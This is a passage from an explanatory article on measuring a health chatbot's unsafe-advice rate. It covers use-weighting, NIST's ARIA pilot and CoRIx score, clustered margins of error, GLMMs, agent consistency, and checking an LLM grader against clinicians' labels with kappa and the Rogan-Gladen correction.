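The testers were still right to hold 100 conversations in each family. If they had split the 400 in proportion to use, 220 would have been about wellness, and these would probably have produced no more than one or two unsafe replies. Only 20 would have been with users in crisis, too few to tell an unsafe rate of 18% from one of 10%. Testing the families equally and weighting them afterwards gives more information about the dangerous ones without giving them too much weight in the total.

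The shares of use are the weak part of this calculation because they are forecasts until the chatbot is released. The company could base them on a small pilot or on the records of a telephone advice line, though people who phone a nurse may ask different things from people who type to a chatbot. It can at least check how much the weighted rate depends on them. If 10% of users were in crisis instead of 5%, and 50% asked about wellness instead of 55%, the rate would rise from 3.5% to 4.4%. If the company's limit for release lay between those two figures, it would need to get better evidence about its users before running more test conversations. The shares can also change after release.

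### When severity should count too

Weighting by use treats every unsafe conversation as equally bad, whereas NIST's definition of risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, a set of slides, gives the example of a lender who estimates both the probability that a borrower will default (8 to 10%) and the resulting loss ($4,250 to $4,500). Lenders can check such estimates against past defaults, but a new chatbot has no record of past harm, and the slides note that measuring the magnitude of consequences requires context.

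Severity is worth including when it could change a decision. Suppose the chatbot's engineers have time for only one repair before release. They can halve the unsafe rate for dose advice, which would lower the weighted rate from 3.5% to 2.9%, or halve it for crises, which would lower it to 3.1%. The dose repair prevents 60 unsafe conversations in every 10,000 and the crisis repair prevents 45, so they should choose the dose repair if all unsafe conversations are equally bad. The crisis repair prevents more harm if an unsafe reply to someone in crisis is, on average, more than a third worse than unsafe dose advice. Most clinicians would probably say it is far worse, so the company can make this choice without settling on an exact severity weight.

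A severity-weighted score is harder to defend as the main figure because its weights are value judgements and the result has no natural unit. A reader can picture 352 unsafe conversations in 10,000, but not a "harm score" of 0.3. Weights also let a large drop in minor faults offset a small rise in fatal ones. If the company would never accept that trade, it should set a separate limit for the worst outcomes. Severity also varies within families, since doubling a dose is usually more dangerous for an infant than for an adult. It is therefore better to have clinicians rate the severity of each unsafe conversation than to give a whole family one weight.

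### NIST's ARIA pilot

A pilot by NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) shows the problems of scenario design more openly than most published evaluations. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on large language models, which NIST tested in three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). In TV Spoilers, the chatbots had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, they had to suggest food that suited a user's diet and preferences, and in Pathfinder, they had to give accurate travel information. ARIA is a research programme, and NIST does not intend it for certification or oversight.

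NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts to check whether an application could do what its developers claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrails. In field testing, people used it as they normally would, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire. Comparing the levels can show whether a fault that attackers can provoke also occurs in ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues planned for hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. The pilot was much smaller, and the results NIST published for three of the applications drew on the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

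Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, producing 1,582 annotations (NIST, 2025). Of these, 964 assessed risk and 391 assessed how useful the replies were. The rest covered content quality, interaction style and how the dialogue unfolded.

### Scenarios that stand in for other risks

NIST uses television spoilers as a proxy for private data, intellectual property and dangerous information, none of which it could safely give to testers. Schwartz and colleagues explain that such a proxy removes the "what" of a risk and keeps the "how". Someone coaxing a chatbot into revealing how a series ends may use the same tricks as someone seeking a home address. The proxy also lets NIST reuse one test environment for years.

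Schwartz and colleagues refer to building tools from "validated proxies", but using spoilers as a proxy for private data still needs evidence. Developers often train models specifically to refuse requests for dangerous or personal information, and that training may have no effect on how a model talks about television. A chatbot could leak spoilers but protect medical records, or the reverse. Evaluators could test a range of applications on both spoilers and invented personal records to see whether the same applications fail at both.

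The risks assigned to each scenario also changed. In Schwartz and colleagues' June 2024 draft of the plan, TV Spoilers represented easier access to information on, for example, dangerous biological materials, and Meal Planner represented worse performance for some groups or in languages other than English. By August, TV Spoilers also covered private data and intellectual property, and Meal Planner covered disparities between groups of users. NIST's instructions to red teamers describe Meal Planner as a stand-in for "risks related to AI personalization such as harmful bias". The pilot ran only in English, so it did not test performance in other languages, which the June draft had included.

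Meal Planner's eight scripted prompts show how wide the gap between scenario and construct can become. Seven ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy, a patient with coeliac disease or a budget of $50. The eighth asks whether the ingredients should include cheese. These prompts can test whether an application respects a dietary restriction at a barbecue, but not whether it serves one group of people worse than another, because that would take many comparable requests from each group. They also leave out most of what NIST invited its field testers to ask about, such as grocery lists, portion sizes and nutrition.

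The health company also uses a proxy. Its testers pretend to be in crisis, because recruiting people who really are would be unethical. The testers may write more clearly and give up sooner than a person in despair, so clinicians with crisis-line experience should at least read the scripts.

### Combining results in a measurement tree

NIST combined the pilot's results in a measurement tree, a type of metric defined in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The leaves are individual observations, such as one annotator's label. Each higher node summarises the nodes directly below it with a function the designer chooses, such as the mean or the maximum. The result is the whole tree rather than just the number at the top, so a reader can trace a bad score to the labels that caused it.

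Both the aggregation function and the grouping affect the result. Greenberg and colleagues give an example with four observations: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the designer pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 2 and uses the mean throughout, the top score is 2. With the maximum throughout, it is 3. If the designer puts 1 in a group by itself and the other three observations together, the mean of the two group means is about 1.7. Grouping therefore weights the observations even when the designer has not chosen any weights. In this case, the observation in its own group counts as much as the other three combined.

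Trees with the same structure can also be compared, but one ranks below another only if its value is no higher at every node. Suppose engineers retrain the health chatbot, and its unsafe rate falls from 12% to 6% for doses but rises from 18% to 20% for crises. The use-weighted rate improves from 3.5% to 3.0%. Under the tree's rule, neither version is better, so the managers can see a trade-off that the use-weighted rate alone doesn't show.

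NIST's tree for the pilot is the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness means that a system keeps working across varied real-world settings and user expectations. The index converts every label and questionnaire answer to a 0-to-10 scale, where higher numbers mean more risk. According to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST planned ten dimensions, including the seven characteristics of trustworthiness in its risk framework. The pilot scored only one, "valid and reliable", which here describes the AI system rather than the metric.

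In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads a NIST division, says that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. But the pilot's trees have a number at the top, and hurried readers will look there first.

### An overall score that rests on eight prompts

Application C, an open-source model that its developers had fine-tuned for meal planning, received an overall risk score of 6.30. NIST's results table contains enough detail to recompute it:

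| Testing level | Annotators' labels | Testers' ratings | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall | | | 6.30 |

The model-testing score is 6.30, the mean of five items that annotators judged: basic functionality (9.00), response quality (7.00), guardrail violations (5.33), and two aspects of usefulness (4.24 and 5.95). The red-teaming and field-testing scores are also means, except that the field testers' 2.03 is the median of their five questionnaire items. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. Greenberg and colleagues confirm these rules.

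Application C's overall score comes entirely from the eight prompts about a barbecue. The results from red teaming and field testing could have been much better or somewhat worse without changing it. A mean of the three levels would have been 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high model-testing scores come from small samples and pass straight up the tree. They offer three possible explanations for the gap between the levels: ordinary users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may cope badly with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not reflect how people really plan meals. The overall score is the same whether the first explanation is right, which would make the application risky for the public, or the last, which would mean that the test was poor.

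Taking the maximum stops a strong result at one level from hiding a failure at another, in keeping with NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. But it also tends to select the level whose risk is most overestimated. Suppose that an application's true risk is 3 at all three levels, and that each measured score is independently equally likely to be 2 or 4. The mean of the three scores would be 3 on average, but the maximum would be 4 in seven cases out of eight, and 3.75 on average. Adding another level of testing can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so an organisation that tests more thoroughly will tend to look worse.

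The overall scores of different applications also depend on different kinds of evidence. Application A, a travel planner, scored 2.88 because of red teaming, and Application B, which handled TV spoilers, scored 4.29 because of field testing. NIST warns that comparing them is not meaningful because their tasks differed. Greenberg and colleagues add that until trees include measurement uncertainty, they are better suited to describing systems than to ranking them.

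The averages lower in the tree also don't account for severity. In Application C's field tests, the annotators' item for irrelevant information scored 7.42 and their item for guardrail violations scored 2.50, and both counted equally. A chatbot that gives irrelevant information can therefore score as risky as one that recommends peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The item for irrelevant information also scored nearly the same for all three applications, at 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing and 4.69 in red teaming, so it does little to distinguish them. NIST intends to explore weighting the items.

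The summary figure for the health chatbot's four families would range from 3.5% with the use-weighted average to 8.6% with the plain average and 18% with the maximum rule. The maximum and the use-weighted average each suit some decisions, but few, if any, call for the plain average.

### Items mapped after the test, and labels that changed

NIST calls the step that links each question to the construct a "crosswalk". In the pilot, NIST designed the questionnaires and annotation protocols to draw out feedback on validity and reliability, as Greenberg and colleagues note, but it mapped individual items to that construct only after testing had finished. Five of the 13 rated items in the field testers' questionnaire entered the index. They covered whether the information was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying, and whether it broke the scenario's rules. NIST left out "I can rely on the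 application". It may have had a good reason, since a user's confidence in a system differs from the system's reliability, but the choice shows how much judgement the mapping involves.

Mapping afterwards also weakens the evidence, even if everyone acts in good faith. Evaluators who already have the answers can see which items make an application look good or bad, and readers cannot rule out that this influenced which items they selected. In future, NIST plans to do the crosswalk while it designs the items. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an application, which moves the programme from reporting on its own pilot to guiding other evaluations.

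The pilot's labels for guardrail violations raise a further doubt. NIST reports them in two forms:

| | Non-calibrated labels | Calibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No determination | 223 | none listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Among the labels that gave a definite answer, 29% indicated a violation before calibration and 18% did after. The report's glossary does not define calibration. The best evidence of its meaning is in Amironesei's workshop slides, *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, which place "annotator feedback and calibration" after annotators apply the labelling scheme and before a second quality review. At that step, annotators give feedback to refine the process. Calibration therefore probably meant getting annotators to interpret the scheme the same way, and perhaps having them revise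 their labels, rather than the statistical calibration of probabilities at issue in fairness disputes.

If so, the fall from 29% to 18% could mean that annotators had been too quick to see violations until they discussed what counted as one. But the two sets of labels may not cover the same dialogues, since the 267 calibrated labels can cover at most 267 of the 508 dialogues. If those were the clearer or milder cases, the share would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. The denominator also matters, because violations were 19% of all 964 non-calibrated labels, including the undecided ones, which is almost the same as after calibration. To tell these explanations apart, NIST would need to compare the labels for the same dialogues before and after calibration and check how often the annotators agreed.

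## Checking that the score is stable

The automated grader marks 64 of the chatbot's 400 test conversations unsafe, so the unsafe-advice rate is 16%. That is nearly double the true plain average of 8.6% assumed earlier, and the grader's mistakes may explain much of the gap. Even with a perfect grader, the company would need to know how much the rate might change if it ran the whole test again.

### What can move a score

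The testers could have written other scenarios, some of them harder, or worded the same ones differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

A model's score can change between runs even when the question stays the same, because a language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. On one expense-reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

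Engineers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, but scores still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software repairs. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which the output at temperature zero depended on how the server grouped requests into batches.

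Settings such as the chatbot's standing instructions can also affect the score, as can the inference engine, the software that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the engine as a source of variation that evaluators had not documented. Suppliers also update their models without notice, so Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, advises evaluators to record version identifiers and access dates and to keep the raw outputs. The health company needs to know which version of the chatbot produced the 16%, though it doesn't need the chatbot to repeat itself word for word.

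### Separating the sources

All of these sources act at once, so a single test can't show which matters. In a repeated-measures study, evaluators run the same scenarios under several combinations of conditions and estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The usual method is generalisability theory, which comes from educational measurement.

For the chatbot, count an unsafe label as 1 and a safe label as 0, and call each combination of settings and software a configuration. A simple model of one label is:

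label = overall rate + scenario + wording + configuration + (scenario × configuration) + remainder

Each term after the overall rate is a deviation that averages zero. The scenario × configuration term allows for an update that makes some scenarios safer and others riskier. The remainder contains random generation and anything else the study did not separate. If the deviations are independent, their variances add up:

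V(label) = V(scenario) + V(wording) + V(configuration) + V(scenario × configuration) + V(remainder)

With *s* scenarios, *w* wordings of each, *c* configurations and *r* runs of every combination, the variance of the average is:

V(average) = V(scenario) ÷ *s* + V(wording) ÷ *sw* + V(configuration) ÷ *c* + V(scenario × configuration) ÷ *sc* + V(remainder) ÷ *swcr*

This version assumes that a wording has the same effect in every configuration. Anyone who doubts that can add another term.

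In the formula, extra runs shrink only the remainder, and extra scenarios don't shrink the configuration term. Suppose the unsafe-advice rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between software versions. If the company tests one version, its estimate for versions in general will have a margin of error of at least 3.9 points, however many scenarios it writes. If it claims only to have measured the version it tested, the configuration term drops out.

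Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they ranked complete systems much more reliably than the underlying models. A complete system is a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few scaffolds.

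The largest source of variance in a score differs from one test to another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for under 3%. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget according to this breakdown of the variance. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, most of the variance involved the choice of grader. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out which source is largest.

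The pilot's wordings must all give models the same instructions. Messing excluded one MMLU prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the system cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from under 3% to 70%.

Kishore uses simulated data to show that repeated runs can make a score look more reliable than it is. Three simulated language models score 120 students' written requests, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. Runs with the same model and instructions agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a single score has a reliability of only 0.74 once the choice of model and instructions counts as a source of error. Five runs with the same model and instructions raise that to 0.78, whereas four runs spread over two models and two versions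 of the instructions raise it to 0.88. These figures don't describe any real model, but the same arithmetic applies to any test in which the conditions affect scores more than chance does.

### Forty scenarios in ten wordings

If the chatbot's 400 conversations were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 400) = 3.6 points

But the testers wrote only 40 scenarios and worded each one 10 ways. If the chatbot gives the parent with the feverish toddler a dangerous answer to one wording, it will probably do so for others, so the tenth wording adds less information than a new scenario would.

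The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios rather than within them. Clustering inflates the variance by a factor called the design effect, which is approximately 1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ* when every scenario has *B* wordings. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

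Suppose the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 conversations carry as much information as 108 independent ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, which raises it from 3.6 points to 6.9, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23% instead of 12% to 20%.

More wordings would barely help:

| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Conversations | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin (points) |
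|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.7 | 108 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 15.7 | 127 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 1.9 | 211 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.3 | 308 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.0 | 400 | 3.6 |

The rates for the four scenario families are much less certain than the overall rate. Each family has 10 scenarios, so with the same correlation, its 100 conversations give about as much information as 27 independent ones. An unsafe rate of 18% for users in crisis would have a margin of error of more than 14 points, too wide to distinguish it from 10%. The testers were right to hold 100 conversations in each family, but they needed to spread them over more than 10 scenarios.

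A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines 2,400 answers from language models, 20 for each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of the benchmark MMLU-Pro as clusters of about 859 questions each. In comparisons between models with neighbouring ranks, the median correlation is only 0.001, but the median design effect is 1.88, and one pair of models has a design effect of 31.5.

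The design effect is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent observations is only a first step, and recommends modelling the clustering directly. Evaluators can also calculate clustered standard errors from the data, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposed for reading tests with several questions about each passage. Clustered standard errors equal the ordinary ones when answers within a cluster are unrelated, and treat each cluster as a single observation when the answers are perfectly correlated.

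Evaluators also need to report what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a developer's report of a fault on 4 of 328 prompts. The developer sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were faulty. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were faulty, which is the rate that matters to users. The health company could make the same mistake by reporting only how many of its 40 scenarios ever produced unsafe advice.

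Because the testers held each of the 400 conversations only once, they can't tell how much of the variation within scenarios comes from wording and how much from chance. Suppose they rerun all of them and find that scenarios account for 30% of the variance, wording for 20% and chance for 50%. Running every conversation five times would reduce the margin only from 6.9 points to 6.5. Doubling the number of scenarios would reduce it to 4.9 with only twice as many conversations, though the testers would also have to write the new scenarios.

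### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The margin also depends on whether the company wants to know about these 40 scenarios or about the wider set they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report known as AI 800-3, formalises this as the difference between *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

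The chatbot's rate on these 40 scenarios has a margin of about 3.0 points, because the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty. Its rate on the wider set has a margin of 6.9 points. The simple calculation gave 3.6 points, which is too large for the 40 scenarios and far too small for the wider set. A release decision concerns the wider set, since patients will raise situations that the testers did not include.

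Developers often publish the narrower kind of interval. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, a GLMM for one system's right-or-wrong answers is:

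log(*pᵢ* ÷ (1 − *pᵢ*)) = *β* + *uᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of success on question *i*, *β* is the system's overall level, and *uᵢ* is how easy that question is compared with the others. Modelling the logarithm of the odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it treats *β* as a fixed number and the *uᵢ* as random draws, usually from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Averaging *p* over that distribution gives generalised accuracy. Hardy and colleagues use a larger model of the same type, with terms for scaffolds and interactions.

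If *p* is the probability that a chatbot conversation is labelled unsafe, a *β* of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.85 between scenarios would reproduce both the 16% rate and the correlation of 0.3. A typical scenario would have an unsafe probability of about 8%, and one that is a standard deviation riskier would have 34%. The riskiest quarter of scenarios would produce about 70% of the unsafe conversations, so the engineers would know to look there first.

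Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

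The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for them. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. A developer could improve results on the table task by studying the questions that models keep getting wrong, but this would help less on the fallacy task.

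The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only when the model is "well specified". Several things could make it fail:

- The questions may not resemble a random draw from the wider set. If the health company's testers favoured alarming scenarios, the interval would describe the kind of scenario that testers write, not the kind that patients bring.
- The normal distribution may fit badly, for example if most scenarios never cause trouble and a few almost always do.
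- Answers may be related in ways the model omits. A GLMM that treated the chatbot's 400 conversations as 400 separate questions would repeat the error of the 3.6-point margin.
- When the analysis covers several systems, a question may be hard for one and easy for another. A model without an interaction term assumes that it is equally hard for all of them.
- There may be too few examples of a condition to estimate its variance. In Kishore's simulation, with four sets of instructions, the estimated variance between them was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

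Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, against the data, but they need more than the answers to tell whether the questions represent real use.

### Consistency in the system itself

An unstable score can also mean that the AI system itself is inconsistent. If the chatbot answers the same question with a safe dose on Monday and a dangerous one on Tuesday, averaging will steady the score, but the user who asked on Tuesday will still have been given a dangerous dose.

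Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this directly. They tested agents built on 15 models, from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. If *p̂* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

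(2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A consistently wrong agent therefore scores 1 by design, because developers can find and fix a fault that always occurs on the same tasks, or keep the agent away from those tasks.

The preprint used a different variance estimate, which gave a consistency score of zero to every task whose attempts did not all succeed or all fail. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The new formula measures consistency across the five attempts and does not estimate consistency over many more. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average over five attempts, although its long-run consistency would be 0.

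In the tracker's results, consistency is only loosely related to accuracy. The four most accurate agents succeeded on 75% to 80% of attempts and had outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87. The ten in the middle, with accuracies from 28% to 71%, scored between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent succeeded on 17% of attempts but scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. This pattern is partly arithmetical, because an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails cannot vary much. But an agent with 50% accuracy had the lowest consistency, 0.55, while another with almost the same accuracy scored 0.67.

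Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Across the 15 agents, this score rises fairly steadily with accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy rises from 17% to 80%. The two scales have different units, so comparing the sizes of these gains is not very informative. The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that one cannot tell how consistent an agent is from its accuracy. This evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and Rabanser and colleagues note that a higher temperature might make agents less reliable.

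Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing. It draws on an earlier round of the same research, which covered 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. It urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Messing's finding that repeated runs are a poor use of a testing budget concerns a different aim, which is to make an average more precise. Reruns do little for that, but they are the only way to find out whether the same user could get a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. The health company could spend most of its budget on new scenarios and rerun a sample of the dangerous ones.

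### Comparing the margin with the decision

Whether a margin of 6.9 points is too wide depends on the decision. If the company's limit for release were 30%, the rate of 16% would pass easily. If the limit were 10%, the managers could not tell whether the chatbot met it, because the interval starts at about 9%. With the simple margin of 3.6 points, they would have wrongly concluded that the test showed the chatbot was over the limit.

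The company can work out in advance how much testing it needs. To get the margin below the 6-point gap between 16% and 10%, it would need 54 scenarios instead of 40, each in 10 wordings. For a margin of 3 points, it would need 213 scenarios in 10 wordings each or 574 in a single wording. The better choice depends on whether writing scenarios or grading conversations costs more. The company should set the number of scenarios before testing starts, because adding more until the interval falls on the preferred side of the limit makes it more likely to get that result by chance.

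Comparing two versions of the chatbot requires a margin on the difference between their scores. Suppose engineers retrain the chatbot and its unsafe rate falls from 16% to 12%. If they tested each version on a different set of 40 scenarios, the margin on the difference would be about 9 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. Testing both versions on the same scenarios removes much of this noise, because a hard scenario is usually hard for both. The engineers would calculate the change in each scenario's unsafe rate and average the 40 changes. If those changes had a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin would be 3.7 points, just small enough to show that the new version does better on scenarios of this kind.

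## Checking the human or automated grader

None of the margins so far allow for consistent mistakes by the grader, which repetition would not average out. The chatbot's grader is a language model, and to find out how often it is wrong, the company needs labels it trusts more than the model's. For health advice, those have to come from clinicians.

### Labelling a sample by hand

Several clinicians label the same sample of conversations separately, without seeing the grader's labels. The company measures how well the clinicians agree with one another, settles on a reference label for each conversation, and then compares the grader's labels with the reference labels.

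How the company draws the sample limits what it can conclude. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists who use AI to turn text into data, explain that a random validation sample supports sound conclusions even if the AI's labels are badly biased, because the researchers observe the errors instead of making assumptions about them. But a random half of the chatbot's 400 conversations would contain only about 17 unsafe ones, too few to show how many the grader misses. So the testers have 200 more conversations with the chatbot, including extra scenarios that the clinicians consider risky. Adding these scenarios does not distort the estimated error rates if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in risky scenarios as in others, which the company should check.

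Choosing which conversations to review by the grader's own labels can bias the estimates of its accuracy. Suppose the clinicians review all 64 conversations that the grader flagged and 136 of the 336 that it passed. They will see every false alarm but fewer than half of the misses. A grader that actually catches 80% of unsafe conversations and passes 90% of safe ones would appear to catch 91% and pass 78%. The company can correct for this by counting each passed conversation that was reviewed about two and a half times, to account for those that were not.

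Two clinicians who each label 95% of conversations safe would agree about 90% of the time even if they labelled at random, so evaluators use statistics that correct for chance agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) explains which statistic suits each study design. Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters, who may change from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing labels and with ordered scales, where confusing "mild" with "severe" should count as a larger disagreement than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

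Poor agreement among the clinicians makes it hard to judge the grader. Suppose 5% of conversations are truly unsafe, and the clinicians label all of these correctly but also label 5% of the safe ones as unsafe. Nearly half of the conversations labelled unsafe would then be safe, and a perfect grader would appear to catch only 51% of the unsafe conversations. Discussion can correct some of these errors, but it can also change the labels substantially, as may have happened with the violation labels in NIST's ARIA pilot, so the company should also keep the labels from before the discussion.

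The grader may also be inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that language models used as graders often gave different scores to the same text on different runs, and that in the worst cases the ratings were almost arbitrary. If the company plans to take a majority vote over three runs, it should validate that vote, because a single run will have different error rates.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

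The clinicians mark 40 of the 200 conversations unsafe. The grader catches 32 of these and wrongly flags 16 of the other 160.

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Grader: safe | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that the grader catches, which here is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of safe conversations that it passes, which here is 144 ÷ 160 = 0.90. The grader and the clinicians give the same label to 176 of the 200 conversations, so their agreement is 88%.

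That sounds high, but a grader that passed everything would have agreed with the clinicians 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce. The clinicians call 20% of the conversations unsafe and the grader calls 24% unsafe. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "unsafe" in 0.20 × 0.24 = 4.8% of cases and "safe" in 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8%, a total of 65.6%. So:

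kappa = (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the most cited scale, by Landis and Koch, anything above 0.61 counts as "substantial". Caban objects that Landis and Koch devised it for human raters in behavioural science, and instead proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to release a system. Alpha for the chatbot's grader is also 0.65, below all three minimums.

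Any fixed threshold has a problem, however, because kappa and alpha depend on how common unsafe advice is as well as on the grader. With sensitivity and specificity held at 0.80 and 0.90, the figures would be:

| True unsafe rate | Rate the grader reports | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.0% | 88% | 0.65 |
| 8.6% | 16.0% | 89% | 0.50 |
| 6% | 14.2% | 89% | 0.43 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 90% | 0.21 |

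As the chatbot gets safer, raw agreement rises slightly and kappa falls sharply, even though the grader's error rates are the same in every row. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore more useful to report. They also show which kind of mistake the grader makes, which is important because missing an overdose is worse than flagging a safe answer.

### Correcting the rate

The second column of the table also shows how much the grader distorts the unsafe-advice rate. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would score 11.4%, and one with a true rate of 6% would score 14.2%. The second gives unsafe advice three times as often, but its score is only about a quarter higher. Most of the flags in both cases are false alarms, because safe conversations far outnumber unsafe ones and the grader wrongly flags some of them.

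The grader's reading is the sum of the unsafe conversations it catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags:

reading = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (reading + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

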